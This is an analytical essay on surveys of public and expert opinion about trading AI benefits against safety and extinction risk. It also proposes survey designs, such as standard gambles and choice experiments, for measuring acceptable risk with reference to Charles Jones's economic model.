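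When people rate goals separately, they often call most of them important. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten US adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Most also rated growing the economy highly, and about half rated technological innovation highly. If someone rates both control and growth as very important, we still don't know which they would give up.

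### How much depends on the alternative

The AI Policy Institute, a US think tank, advocates stronger regulation of advanced AI, although it describes its work as independent research and polling. In June 2026 it surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels. The survey is useful here mainly because it offered the same people several different choices.

In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 78% of respondents chose mandatory safety and security standards for advanced AI, while 8% chose no regulation. An earlier poll by the institute for the news site Transformer offered a stricter version that included approval by a government board before release. In that poll, 73% chose the stricter version and 7% chose no regulation, according to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*.

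The 2026 survey also included the option of a temporary ban on building systems more powerful than today's until research proves they would be safe. Respondents preferred this ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Most people who chose the ban over no regulation must therefore have stopped choosing it when the alternative was standards, so the first result alone would greatly overstate how many people want development to stop.

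Respondents who chose standards over a ban did not clearly accept any risk, because that option offered both more powerful AI and strong protection, and they were not told how much danger would remain. The 21% who still chose the ban were willing to wait for more powerful AI, and so to delay any cures or higher incomes they expected from it.

Another question in the survey asked people to choose between "AI opportunity" and "AI safety review". In the full wording, published in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), the government would either help American companies develop AI quickly or check advanced models for serious risks such as cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. Safety review won by 69% to 19%. The options were rather unequal, though, because the second listed specific dangers while the first didn't mention cures, higher wages or anything else that most voters would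 gain.

The low support for innovation may reflect how the institute described it as much as how strongly people want safety. Another question asked which of two goals mattered more in AI policy. Only 17% chose giving developers the freedom to innovate and bring the benefits of AI to the public, over keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage. Innovation did as badly in this comparison as it did against safety review.

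### Optimists who choose safety

The seven-country experiment can test whether optimists always choose innovation and pessimists always choose safety, because its respondents had already judged whether AI was an opportunity or a risk. If they did, forced choices would add little to optimism polls. The researchers left out people who chose the midpoint of the scale and found that the preference for safety was substantially stronger among those who saw AI as a risk than among those who saw it as an opportunity.

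The people who saw AI as an opportunity were probably not indifferent to safety. Answers leaned towards opportunity in most of the countries. If that group had made up half of the sample and had no preference, everyone else would have needed an average preference for safety of 25 points to produce the overall result, which is higher than the average in any of the seven countries, including Britain.

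The difference was also modest on a question about regulation in general. After adjustment for country, age, income and other characteristics, people who saw AI as a risk agreed more strongly that AI requires regulation than people who saw it as an opportunity, by 0.63 points on a scale with a midpoint of 4. The average for the whole sample was 5.28, so even those who saw an opportunity must have tended to agree. Whether people saw AI as an opportunity or a risk accounted for only about 1% of the variation in respondents' support for regulation.

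In the American Quinnipiac poll, 34% of people expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, and 14% of the whole sample did not support safety standards that might slow AI down. Even if everyone in that 14% was an optimist, optimists who supported the standards would make up at least 20% of the sample, or about 59% of all optimists.

In the Gallup poll, 31% of Americans trusted AI somewhat or fully to make fair and unbiased decisions. The results Vigers and Lall report imply that about 77% of this group chose safety rules and 16% chose speed, compared with about 81% and 6% of everyone else. People who trusted AI were more than twice as likely to choose speed, but most of them still chose safety.

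People can also want AI to succeed and still put safety first. Vigers and Lall found that 79% of Americans thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% must have wanted both this lead and the safety rules. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans were optimistic about scientific advances from AI but wanted companies to slow its development without stopping it.

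A prediction that those who answered favourably would choose speed would therefore usually be wrong. But this is evidence about priorities, and an optimist who puts safety first could still have a high or low risk cutoff.

### Is "safety" too easy to choose?

Hardly anyone is against safety. A respondent with no opinion about AI may choose it because it sounds responsible, whereas "innovation" is abstract and may bring to mind the profits of technology firms. Support for safety could therefore be high even among people who would not give up much for it.

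The seven-country experiment was designed to reduce this problem. Before each set of proposals, respondents read a short text about the benefits and dangers of AI. The text about work mentioned productivity and economic growth as well as job losses, and the one about warfare mentioned battlefield advantages as well as arms races. Both aims were described in neutral phrases of similar length, and the earlier questions about AI used balanced scales. Because each proposal also had other features, respondents could choose innovation without openly declaring that safety mattered less.

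These steps seem to have helped. When Americans in the experiment had to choose directly between safety and innovation, they chose safety about 65% of the time. In the Gallup poll, about 90% of Americans who had an opinion chose safety. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the other features and careless answers both pulled the experimental result towards 50%. But many people were clearly willing to choose innovation. In China, people chose it about half the time, so a pleasant word alone can't decide the answer everywhere.

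The wording still slightly favours safety, because the safety option mentions protecting people from harm, while the innovation option doesn't mention a benefit or who would receive it. A fairer question might pair "people's safety against AI harms" with "people's income from AI progress". The two aims also overlap in policing and warfare. A woman who thinks better facial recognition would protect her from violent crime could choose innovation because she wants to be safe.

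### How much slower?

None of these questions states how much progress people would lose. The phrase "even if it slows AI development" could mean waiting a month for a better chatbot or decades for a cure for cancer, and few people would feel the same about both.

In Charles Jones's model, the choice between safety and speed depends on how much safety rules would slow growth. For an average American with a risk aversion (γ) of 2, a future with 10% growth from AI and no catastrophe is worth 341.7. A one-time 1% chance of extinction would lower its expected value to about 338.3. If safety rules removed that risk but cut growth to 8%, the future would be worth 340, and this person should choose safety. If the rules cut growth to 3%, the future would be worth 330, and this person should choose speed. A survey that asked only about "slower" development would not distinguish between these two cases.

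How much the risk falls matters just as much. If the rules that cut growth to 8% lowered the chance of extinction only from 1% to 0.9%, they would no longer be worth the lost growth. A respondent who chooses safety has to guess both the loss of growth and the reduction in risk, and researchers can't tell from the answer what either guess was.

People who expect little from AI can also choose safety while giving up almost nothing. A retired man who never uses AI and doubts it will raise his pension loses nothing he wants when he chooses slower development, so his choice may make him look more cautious than he is.

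### Jobs, police and weapons

The harms in these questions are also different from a catastrophe that kills everyone. In the seven-country experiment, they were job losses, biased policing, violations of privacy and weapons with little human oversight. The preference for safety was 12.1 points for work, 11.8 for policing and 13.7 for warfare, so it was less than two points higher for warfare than for work. This small difference could mean the severity of the harm has little influence, or that people think military innovation protects them too. Neither possibility would justify extending the results to human extinction.

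The AI Policy Institute's questions deal more directly with catastrophe. In one, 78% preferred standards to no regulation, and those standards would have to prevent AI from helping people create bioweapons and from escaping human control. In another, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it. But the institute did not define what would count as a demonstration. Someone who would accept a 1% chance of losing control could agree with the statement, and so could someone who would accept only a one-in-a-million chance.

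## Surveys that ask about extinction

Some pollsters, most of them in the United States, ask people whether AI will end humanity. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes the US magazine's poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026. Of those polled, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important political issues.

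Survey questions about extinction measure perceived risk, not the highest risk people would accept. But when pollsters also ask the same people about AI's benefits, we can tell how many both have hope for AI and believe it could kill everyone.

### A cure for cancer and the end of humanity

Yahoo/YouGov (2025) polled 1,770 US adults in October 2025 on how likely several predictions about AI were to come true "at some point in the future". Sixty percent thought AI was likely to become so advanced that it would help solve problems like curing cancer and stopping climate change, and 53% thought it was likely to destroy humanity. Since the same people answered both questions, at least 13% must have thought both were likely. If the two answers were unrelated, the share would be about 32%.

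These beliefs are compatible. Someone might expect AI to cure cancer in the 2030s and to kill everyone a century later. They might also think that any AI powerful enough to cure cancer could kill everyone.

However, "likely" in these answers does not always mean a chance above 50%. In the same poll, 47% thought AI would have a mostly negative effect on humanity, so at least 6% of respondents must have called it likely that AI would destroy humanity without calling its effect mostly negative. Most of the 53% chose "somewhat likely", which some people may use for anything they consider a real possibility. The results also include no "not sure" answers to the question about destroying humanity, so people with no opinion probably had to guess.

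An earlier poll shows how loosely people use these words. In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 US adult citizens about nine possible causes of human extinction. Of the respondents, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 25% thought the same of an alien invasion.

In that poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Age may explain part of the difference, since adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 64 to be concerned. Still, many people who found AI useful enough to use often were worried that it could end humanity.

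### AI researchers who expect good outcomes

The best evidence that optimism and fear of catastrophe can go together comes from people who work on AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Respondents were asked to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Human extinction was the example given of an extremely bad effect.

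Most respondents (68.3%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48.4% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. So about a third of all respondents were optimists who saw a substantial risk of catastrophe. Among the pessimists, 58.6% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

The median probability researchers gave for an extremely bad outcome was 5%, close to the 4.9% cutoff that Charles Jones calculates for 10% growth when risk aversion (γ) is 2. Someone with those preferences who accepted that estimate would be nearly indifferent between building AI and not building it. If AI also halved mortality, the same person's cutoff would be 29%, and building it would be an easy decision. The survey did not ask the researchers for their own cutoffs.

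Asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% of the researchers chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. Across the survey, 57.8% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If the people who answered the question about pace were typical of all respondents, at least about 23% both saw this much risk and were most optimistic about progress at the current speed or faster.

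These researchers come closer to accepting a risk they take seriously than anyone in the public polls. But some may think faster progress would make AI safer, perhaps by helping responsible developers stay ahead. They were also not asked whether they would prefer a world without such powerful machines, so their answers do not put a lower bound on their cutoffs.

### How firm are the experts' numbers?

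Grace and colleagues also asked different researchers one of three more direct questions about extinction. The median estimate was 5% that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 10% when the question specified human inability to control AI as the cause. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome, so the second estimate should not be higher than the first. The discrepancy shows that even experts' estimates are rough.

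The wording also includes disempowerment, in which people survive but permanently lose control of their fate. Jones's model assigns extinction a value of zero, so a person who thinks life without human control would still be worth something would need to adjust these estimates before using them in his formula.

Only 15% of the researchers invited took part, and who takes part can greatly affect the results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the study of a Harvard University event, used a question adapted from the researcher survey. Attendees' median answer before the event was in the 40% to 60% range. People who choose to attend an event about AI risk are probably more worried than most, although the Harvard question also had slightly different wording and fixed answer ranges.

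The 2023 survey still seems to be the most recent in its series. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, which appeared in November 2026, compares the answers of 241 AI models with human answers and uses 2023 figures for researchers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives newer estimates from a different group of experts. In May and June 2026, the institute asked them about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow, and at 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans across mental and physical tasks by 2030.

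Rapid progress is also the scenario most likely to bring the large benefits in the economic models. An estimate of the risk under rapid progress is therefore more relevant to someone's cutoff for accepting that risk than an average over slow and rapid futures. The experts' 10% is not a chance of extinction, though. If only a tenth of humanity died, and Jones's simplification is right, that 10% chance would be about as bad as a 1% chance of extinction.

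The institute also asked the public about a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. The public gave it a 35% chance, compared with 62% from the median expert. It would be strange for half of Americans to think AI will probably destroy humanity if the public doubts that it will kill even 50 people by 2050. The polls have different samples and time limits, but the contrast is another reason not to read "likely" as a probability above 50%.

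### The public's estimates in numbers

In June 2023, the US research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,407 American adults to estimate, as a percentage, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. After the sample was adjusted to resemble the US population, the average answer was 26% and the median was 15%. The most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of US adults would have answered exactly zero.

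The average is so high because a minority gave very large numbers. If everyone's limit for acceptable risk were 20%, the average would make it seem that the public thinks AI is too dangerous, even though more than half of people gave a risk below that limit. How people are asked for the number can also change their estimates greatly.

Two months earlier, the same organisation had asked 2,444 other adults about AI. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) found that 48% expected more good than harm and 31% expected more harm than good. It also found that 22% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% thought it was within ten years. The April respondents did not give percentages, so we can't tell how the optimists among them would have answered the June survey. People who thought extinction more likely were more supportive of a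 pause on some AI research, while those who clearly expected more good than harm were especially likely to oppose one.

Far fewer figures come from outside the United States. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in advanced AI development, lists a Public First poll in which Britons put the chance of extinction from AI at 9%, and an Australian survey in which 80% thought AI risk should be a global priority. In a German survey it lists, 14% expected AI to have a positive influence on the world and 40% a negative one, but the question did not mention extinction.

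Britain, Australia and Germany are all rich countries, so these figures can't show whether people in China, India and Indonesia favour AI because they think the risk of extinction is low or because they would accept a higher risk.

### Low on the list of political issues

A quarter of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not rank it among their top two issues. The Argument reported this under a headline suggesting that they "don't care", but the ranking does not show that they have accepted the risk.

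Each voter could choose only two issues, and many have more immediate problems. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 71% were concerned about being able to afford groceries. A father who struggles to pay for food may rank the economy first and still be unwilling to risk his children's lives for faster growth.

Believing that extinction is likely hardly seems to affect how people rank AI. In the Argument poll, about 2% of voters must have both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two. That is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely, compared with about 5% of everyone else. The ranking must therefore depend mostly on other things. Voters may think the danger is far away, that the parties would handle it the same way, or that no government could prevent it.

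Nuclear war is a helpful comparison. Elsey and Moss found that in April 2023, 42% of Americans thought it was the most likely cause of human extinction, while 4% chose AI. Few of those 42% would choose a candidate mainly for their policy on nuclear weapons, but that doesn't mean the others among them have consented to a nuclear war.

People can also want action on a danger they rarely worry about. In a June 2023 poll, 68% of Americans worried only a little or not at all in daily life about the negative effects of AI. But 59% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so at least 27% must have been in both groups.

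How people rank catastrophic risk also depends on the other options they are given. In the Australian survey that PauseAI cites, people chose among problems caused by AI rather than among all political issues, and 64% wanted the government to focus on catastrophic outcomes, compared with 25% for job losses and 5% for bias.

Voters' low ranking of AI could also change quickly. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, argues that AI's dangers will seem theoretical to voters until they feel the effects. He compares this to abortion in the United States, where polls did not show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would hurt Republicans until it happened. If he is right, voters who now rank AI low could turn against it without any change in how much risk they will accept.

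### "Only when it is proved safe"

Other surveys ask whether companies should have to meet a condition before they build very powerful AI. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports on a survey of 2,000 US adults, commissioned in autumn 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that advocates limits on advanced AI. In the survey, 64% thought either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it.

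This figure combines people who chose "never" with people who would allow superhuman AI after such proof. The polling firm's report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), puts the first group at 30%, which leaves about 34% in the second. Another 16% favoured developing it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

We cannot infer the largest risk a person would accept from their demand for proof, because people have different ideas of what counts as proof. Someone can demand proof and still be willing to accept a fairly large risk. Suppose a woman would accept up to a 5% risk of extinction, and she thinks the risk is equally likely to be zero or 8%. Her average estimate is 4%, so she would build superhuman AI today if it were her only opportunity. But if a year of research could show which figure is right, she would do better to wait, then go ahead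 if the risk is zero and refuse if it is 8%. She demands proof because she thinks the information is worth the delay, even though she would accept some risk.

The 30% who chose "never" may not have a cutoff of zero either. Some may think safety is impossible to prove. Others may object to superhuman AI even if everyone survives, since 65% of respondents said replacing human decision-making was a good reason not to develop it.

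A newer poll, *AI Principles* (2026), sets a stricter condition. It asked 1,004 likely US voters in February 2026 whether they agreed that governments should prohibit superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably, "with strong public support". Forty-five percent agreed strongly, 24% agreed somewhat, and 24% were unsure. Someone who is not worried about extinction could agree because they think the public should have a say in such a large change, so the responses don't measure views about danger alone.

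### The closest questions to a tradeoff

A few questions mention benefits and dangers together. Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026) reports a survey of 1,000 US adults in May 2026. Thirty-five percent agreed that, on balance, the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, 37% disagreed and 27% did neither. The statement does not define the benefits or risks, so it has the same problem as the Ipsos question about benefits and drawbacks.

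In the survey for the Future of Life Institute, 2,000 adults read a description of superhuman AI and then rated several reasons for and against developing it. 58% said that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop it, and 66% said that the potential extinction of humanity was a good reason not to. At least 24% must have thought both were good reasons.

These answers also give economists reason to doubt that longer lives would persuade people to take large risks. In Jones's model, halving mortality raises the cutoff far more than faster growth does. But more respondents thought that solving major scientific challenges (67%) or creating abundance (66%) was a good reason to develop AI beyond expert level than thought the same of ending disease, ageing and death. Yet 83% thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop less powerful, expert-level AI, so some people may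 want cures without wanting to live for centuries.

Another 23% said that extinction was a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI. These respondents may accept the risk, or they may think that extinction will not happen. The wording is also confusing, and some may have answered "bad" simply because extinction would be bad.

People who knew more about AI tended to see both more promise and more danger in it. Of those who scored highest on questions about what AI can already do, 79% thought extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored lowest. The high scorers were also more likely to see curing diseases as a good reason to develop expert-level AI (91% against 68%).

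None of these questions asks people whether they would accept a stated probability of extinction in exchange for a stated benefit. The table shows what the closest questions leave out.

| Survey | Question in brief | Benefit | Chance of extinction | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov, 2025: 1,770 US adults | How likely is AI to help cure cancer? To destroy humanity? | Named | Respondents judge it in words | None |
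| Bryson Gillette, 2025: 2,000 US adults | Is this a good reason to develop superhuman AI, or not to? | Named | Mentioned without a number | None; people rate each reason separately |
| Bryson Gillette, 2025: same sample | When, if ever, should companies develop superhuman AI? | Described before the question | No number | When to develop it |
| Verasight, 2026: 1,000 US adults | Do the benefits of AI outweigh the risks? | Not named | Not mentioned | None |
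| Grace and colleagues, 2023: AI researchers | What pace of progress would make you most optimistic? | Not named | Respondents estimate it in another question | How fast to go |

Bryson Gillette's survey comes closest to testing whether optimism about AI implies acceptance of catastrophe risk, because the same people considered a named benefit, the possibility of extinction and whether companies should go ahead. Respondents who saw good reasons on both sides had to decide without knowing whether the chance of extinction was one in ten or one in a million.

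## How to measure the tradeoff directly

To find out how much risk people would accept, researchers have to state a benefit and a probability of extinction in the same question. Doctors and economists already ask about smaller risks this way. Three of their methods would suit AI: the standard gamble, the choice experiment and willingness-to-pay questions. Only the standard gamble directly gives the highest risk a person would accept.

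### Raising the risk until people refuse

In hospitals, the standard gamble measures how much risk of death a patient would accept for a better result. To apply it to AI, an interviewer might offer a tenfold rise in everyone's income with a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. If the respondent accepts, the interviewer raises the chance to 1 in 100,000, then 1 in 10,000, and so on until the respondent refuses. Someone who accepts 1 in 1,000 but refuses 1 in 100 has a cutoff between 0.1% and 1%, and asking about 1 in 200 would narrow it further.

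This method gives a cutoff for each person, so researchers don't need an economic model to report what share of people would accept a 1% risk. But each cutoff applies to only one benefit. An interviewer who wants to compare higher incomes with longer lives has to repeat the procedure, which tires respondents.

### Varying growth, life expectancy and risk

A choice experiment would resemble the seven-country one on safety and innovation, except that each plan would specify income growth, life expectancy and the risk of extinction. One plan might offer 10% growth with a 1% risk of extinction, and the other 3% growth and 20 more years of life with a 2% risk.

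Researchers can then estimate how much each feature adds to a plan's appeal. Suppose each percentage point of growth adds 0.2 to a plan's score, each extra year of life adds 0.06, and each percentage point of extinction risk subtracts 0.4. The average respondent would accept half a percentage point of risk for one more point of growth, and 1.5 points of risk for ten more years of life. This is the best method for testing Charles Jones's conclusion that longer lives justify much more risk than higher incomes do.

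*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia chose between AI systems that followed different ethical principles, such as privacy and fairness. Of the four groups the researchers identified from these choices, the largest, with 47% of participants, had no particular preference for any principle except responsibility. If nearly half the people in an experiment on extinction had similarly weak preferences, the average exchange rate between growth and risk would describe very few participants.

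### Paying for a lower risk

A question about willingness to pay assumes that companies will build AI anyway. Researchers might tell people that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone within ten years, then ask what share of their income they would give up each year for safety work that halves that chance. The answer measures how much people value safety, not the highest risk they would accept.

We can estimate the value of a year of life, v, which is also an input to the economic models, by asking similar questions about a person's own death. If a woman would pay $5,000 once to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, she values her life at $5 million. Spread over 40 remaining years, that is $125,000 a year. If she consumes $40,000 a year, dividing the first figure by the second gives a v of about 3, half the figure Jones uses for the average American.

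A survey question about this tradeoff has to specify how far the risk would fall. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) asked 185 Americans how much of the world's income should go towards reducing the risk of extinction from any cause. The median answer was 11%, and people thought the world was already spending 2%. We can't work out a value of life from the 11%, because the question didn't specify how much the spending would reduce the risk.

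The date of the danger matters too. In the model by Growiec and Prettner, impatience affects what a planner would pay to avoid extinction in 100 years much more than what the planner would pay to avoid immediate extinction. If a question doesn't give a date, someone who offers a small payment may think the danger is far away or may not much mind it.

### A sample question

This question could form one step of a standard gamble:

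> Suppose the world has to decide this year whether to switch on an advanced AI system. If the system works, everyone in the world, including you, will have ten times the income they would otherwise have had, from next year onwards. It will not change how long people live. There is a 1 in 100 chance that the system will kill every human being within a year. After that year, it will pose no further danger. If the world does not switch it on, incomes will double about every 35 years. Scientists have already made the system as safe as they can. Waiting would not lower the risk, and there will be no second chance to switch it on. Should the world switch it on?

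The interviewer would repeat the question with higher or lower risks. Jones's simplest formula assumes infinite consumption, which nobody can imagine. But for an average American with a risk aversion (γ) of 2, a tenfold rise in income gives a similar cutoff, 6.5% compared with 7.1% for infinite consumption.

The paragraph about waiting can change the answer a great deal. If the same American thought that ten years of safety research would reduce the risk to 1%, they would prefer waiting to any immediate risk above about 3%, even though they would accept up to 6.5% if they had to choose between now and never. Jones acknowledges that delaying AI may be best while the risk is still falling, and that his calculations apply once it can't fall any further. A researcher who wants to study waiting should make it a separate option, with its own stated delay and risk.

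### From an answer to γ

Suppose a woman who answers these questions refuses any risk above 1%. To find her γ, we can use Jones's formula for infinite consumption. If v is 6 and growth without AI (g₀) equals the discount rate (ρ−b+m), as in his main case, the formula shortens to

δ* = 1 / (γ × (6γ − 5))

For a cutoff of 1%, γ × (6γ − 5) must equal 100, and the positive solution is γ ≈ 4.5. A person with this γ is much more cautious than anyone in Jones's table of cutoffs, where the highest γ is 3.

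The result depends on her having ignored any improvement in health. If she also imagined that AI would halve the death rate, her cutoff would follow a different formula:

δ* = 25% + 75% × 1 / (γ × (6γ − 5))

In Jones's model, even someone who puts no value on extra income would accept a 25% risk in exchange for a halved death rate, so the acceptable risk in that case can't fall below 25%. The table shows what γ each answer would imply in the two cases.

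| Highest risk the person accepts | γ if they imagined higher income only | γ if they also imagined a halved death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 1.8 | None |
| 5% | 2.3 | None |
| 1% | 4.5 | None |
| 0.1% | 13.3 | None |

If the woman was imagining longer lives, no γ fits her answer, so the figure of 4.5 is meaningless. She might not want a longer life, or might not believe the AI would deliver it. She might also think extinction is far worse than the model assumes. To explain her answer that way with γ at 2, she would have to consider the loss of humanity about 43 times as bad as Jones's planner does.

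The mistake can also make people look reckless. A man with a γ of 2 who expects AI to halve the death rate would accept a risk of up to 30.4%. An analyst who thought he was considering only income would infer a γ of about 1.3 and predict that he would accept a 17% risk for 10% growth, when the most he would actually accept for that growth is 4.9%.

In the sample question, the system will not change how long people live, but some respondents will forget this or not believe it. Interviewers should therefore ask respondents afterwards what they imagined.

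### Small probabilities

Most people have little practice with probabilities below 1%, and may treat 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 as the same "tiny chance". They can also fail to adjust their answers to the number of lives at stake.

Coleman and colleagues asked how likely human extinction would have to be this century for preventing it to become the highest priority of governments and society. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in a Chinese sample. These figures are surprisingly high for an event that would kill everyone, but they don't show the most risk people would accept from AI. Someone could refuse to gamble on AI at a much lower risk without wanting to put preventing extinction ahead of hospitals and schools.

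In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, the researchers first asked half of them the same question about a risk to a city of one million people. This lowered the median answer for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, presumably because the comparison made people notice how much worse extinction would be. Extinction would kill eight billion people, 8,000 times as many as live in the city, so people who cared only about the number of deaths would set a limit 8,000 times lower for it.

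This insensitivity probably makes stated cutoffs too high. A man who would refuse any risk above 1 in 10,000 if he thought about it might say 1% because that is the smallest probability he normally uses. The analyst would then estimate his γ as far too low.

Teaching people the arithmetic may not solve the problem. Coleman and colleagues gave some respondents 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying the likelihood of an event by the harm it would do. About 85% of them got at least two of three practice problems right, but the median likelihood at which they thought extinction should become the top priority was 20%, almost the same as the 22% among people without training.

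People would probably understand the risks better if researchers wrote each one with the same denominator, such as 1 in 100,000 and 1,000 in 100,000, and showed it as dots on a page. Researchers should also ask about a smaller disaster first, and ask different people about different levels of risk. If as many people accept a 5% risk as accept a 0.05% risk, they aren't paying attention to the number.

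### People who refuse every gamble

Some people will refuse every extinction risk they are offered, like the cancer patients who refused any added risk of early death. A few may be willing to accept a risk, but only one smaller than the lowest offered. Others may object on principle to gambling with humanity, or may not want to think about the question.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that reminders of death make people defensive, and that extinction by AI is too abstract for most people to relate to their own lives. When they tested messages about AI on 1,063 people, extinction was the least effective theme in every demographic group. The researchers want to mobilise the public on AI, and they tested persuasion rather than gambles. But survey respondents who are offered gambles can easily stop thinking about an unpleasant subject by refusing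 them all.

The average cutoff depends on how researchers count people who refuse any risk. If 70 out of 100 people have a cutoff of 5% and the other 30 refuse any risk, the average is 3.5% if we count the refusals as zero and 5% if we leave them out. We also can't convert the refusals into a value of γ.

A follow-up question could lower the risk to one in a billion and offer a larger benefit, such as the end of all disease. People who accept this have a very low cutoff, while those who still refuse probably object to the trade itself. The interviewer should ask those who refuse for their reasons, and the results should show them as a separate group.

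### Text boxes, sliders and buttons

The probabilities people give depend on how they enter their answers. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four small polls of about 570 Americans in total. The research group asked people how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, showed them an argument about the danger, and asked again. Some people typed a number, some moved a slider, and others pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%.

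People who used buttons gave substantially lower probabilities than people who used a slider, even before reading an argument. AI Impacts suspects that the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. Slider users changed their answers more often, in both directions, perhaps because they could not find the same spot twice.

The text around the question also affected people's answers. In the first poll, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. After AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, slightly more people raised their estimates than lowered them. AI Impacts also included a dummy argument, that AI might contribute a lot to music production, which gave no reason to expect a catastrophe. Respondents still rated it as one of the most compelling arguments.

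AI Impacts calls the work "small and scrappy", and the work measured perceived risk, not the risk people would accept. But naming a cutoff is probably at least as hard as estimating a risk, since it is even less familiar. Buttons with low ranges would then push cutoffs down, and a standard gamble that starts at 50% would probably push them up. Researchers can measure this error by assigning formats and starting points at random, and by asking some people again a few weeks later. If text boxes give a median of 5% and buttons give 1%, researchers should report both.

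### Imaginary money and imaginary danger

These questions are hypothetical, so people's answers don't affect their income or their risk of death. In experiments with ordinary goods, people usually say they would pay more than they actually pay when asked for the money. Questions about willingness to pay therefore probably overstate how much people would give up for safety.

Coleman and colleagues found a similar weakness in statements that people can agree with without giving anything up. In one American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. In another, people had to rank eight issues, and extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order.

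The direction of the error is less clear for the standard gamble. The choice is hypothetical, so a young man might accept a 10% risk because it feels daring, and his mother might refuse a 0.01% risk because refusing feels responsible and she isn't really giving up a tenfold income.

Researchers can test respondents' answers about small risks against real behaviour, though they can't do this for answers about extinction. They could ask respondents how much extra pay they would want for a job with an additional 1 in 10,000 chance of death, then compare the answers with the extra pay workers in such jobs actually get. If respondents ask for five times the market rate, that is some reason to think their answers about extinction are too cautious as well. Telling respondents, truthfully, that a regulator will read the results may also help.

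### The end of humanity and one's own death

Jones treats a risk of extinction as no worse than an equal risk of individual death. If a respondent disagrees, we can't infer γ from her answer. The woman who refused any risk above 1% might have a γ of 4.5, but her answer fits equally well with a γ of 2 if she considers the loss of humanity 7.6 times as bad as Jones's planner does.

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) studied how bad people think extinction is by comparing three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Going from 80% to 100% kills far fewer people than going from nobody to 80%, so nearly all the difference between the two catastrophes is the loss of humanity's future. Among people who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst, only 23% in Britain and 19% in the United States thought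 the difference in badness was greater between the two catastrophes than between no catastrophe and the 80% one.

When the researchers reminded people of the long-term consequences, the shares rose to 50% in Britain and 39% in the United States. They rose to 77% and 67% when the text described a future without war, crime or depression for the survivors. Most people apparently thought first of the victims and considered the lost future only when reminded of it.

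A question about AI could have the same effect. If it describes a world in which everyone has ten times their present income, people may think about how much extinction would destroy and so accept less risk. The same person might accept a higher risk for a duller-sounding benefit that they valued just as much.

Schubert and colleagues compared extinction with a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, so their results don't test Jones's assumption directly. Asking people about two gambles would. In the first, there is a 1% chance that the AI kills everybody. In the second, the AI is certain to kill 1% of people, chosen by lottery. Each person's risk of death is 1% in both. If a respondent would accept a risk of up to 5% in the lottery but only 1% for extinction, the difference shows how much extra weight she gives to the end of humanity.

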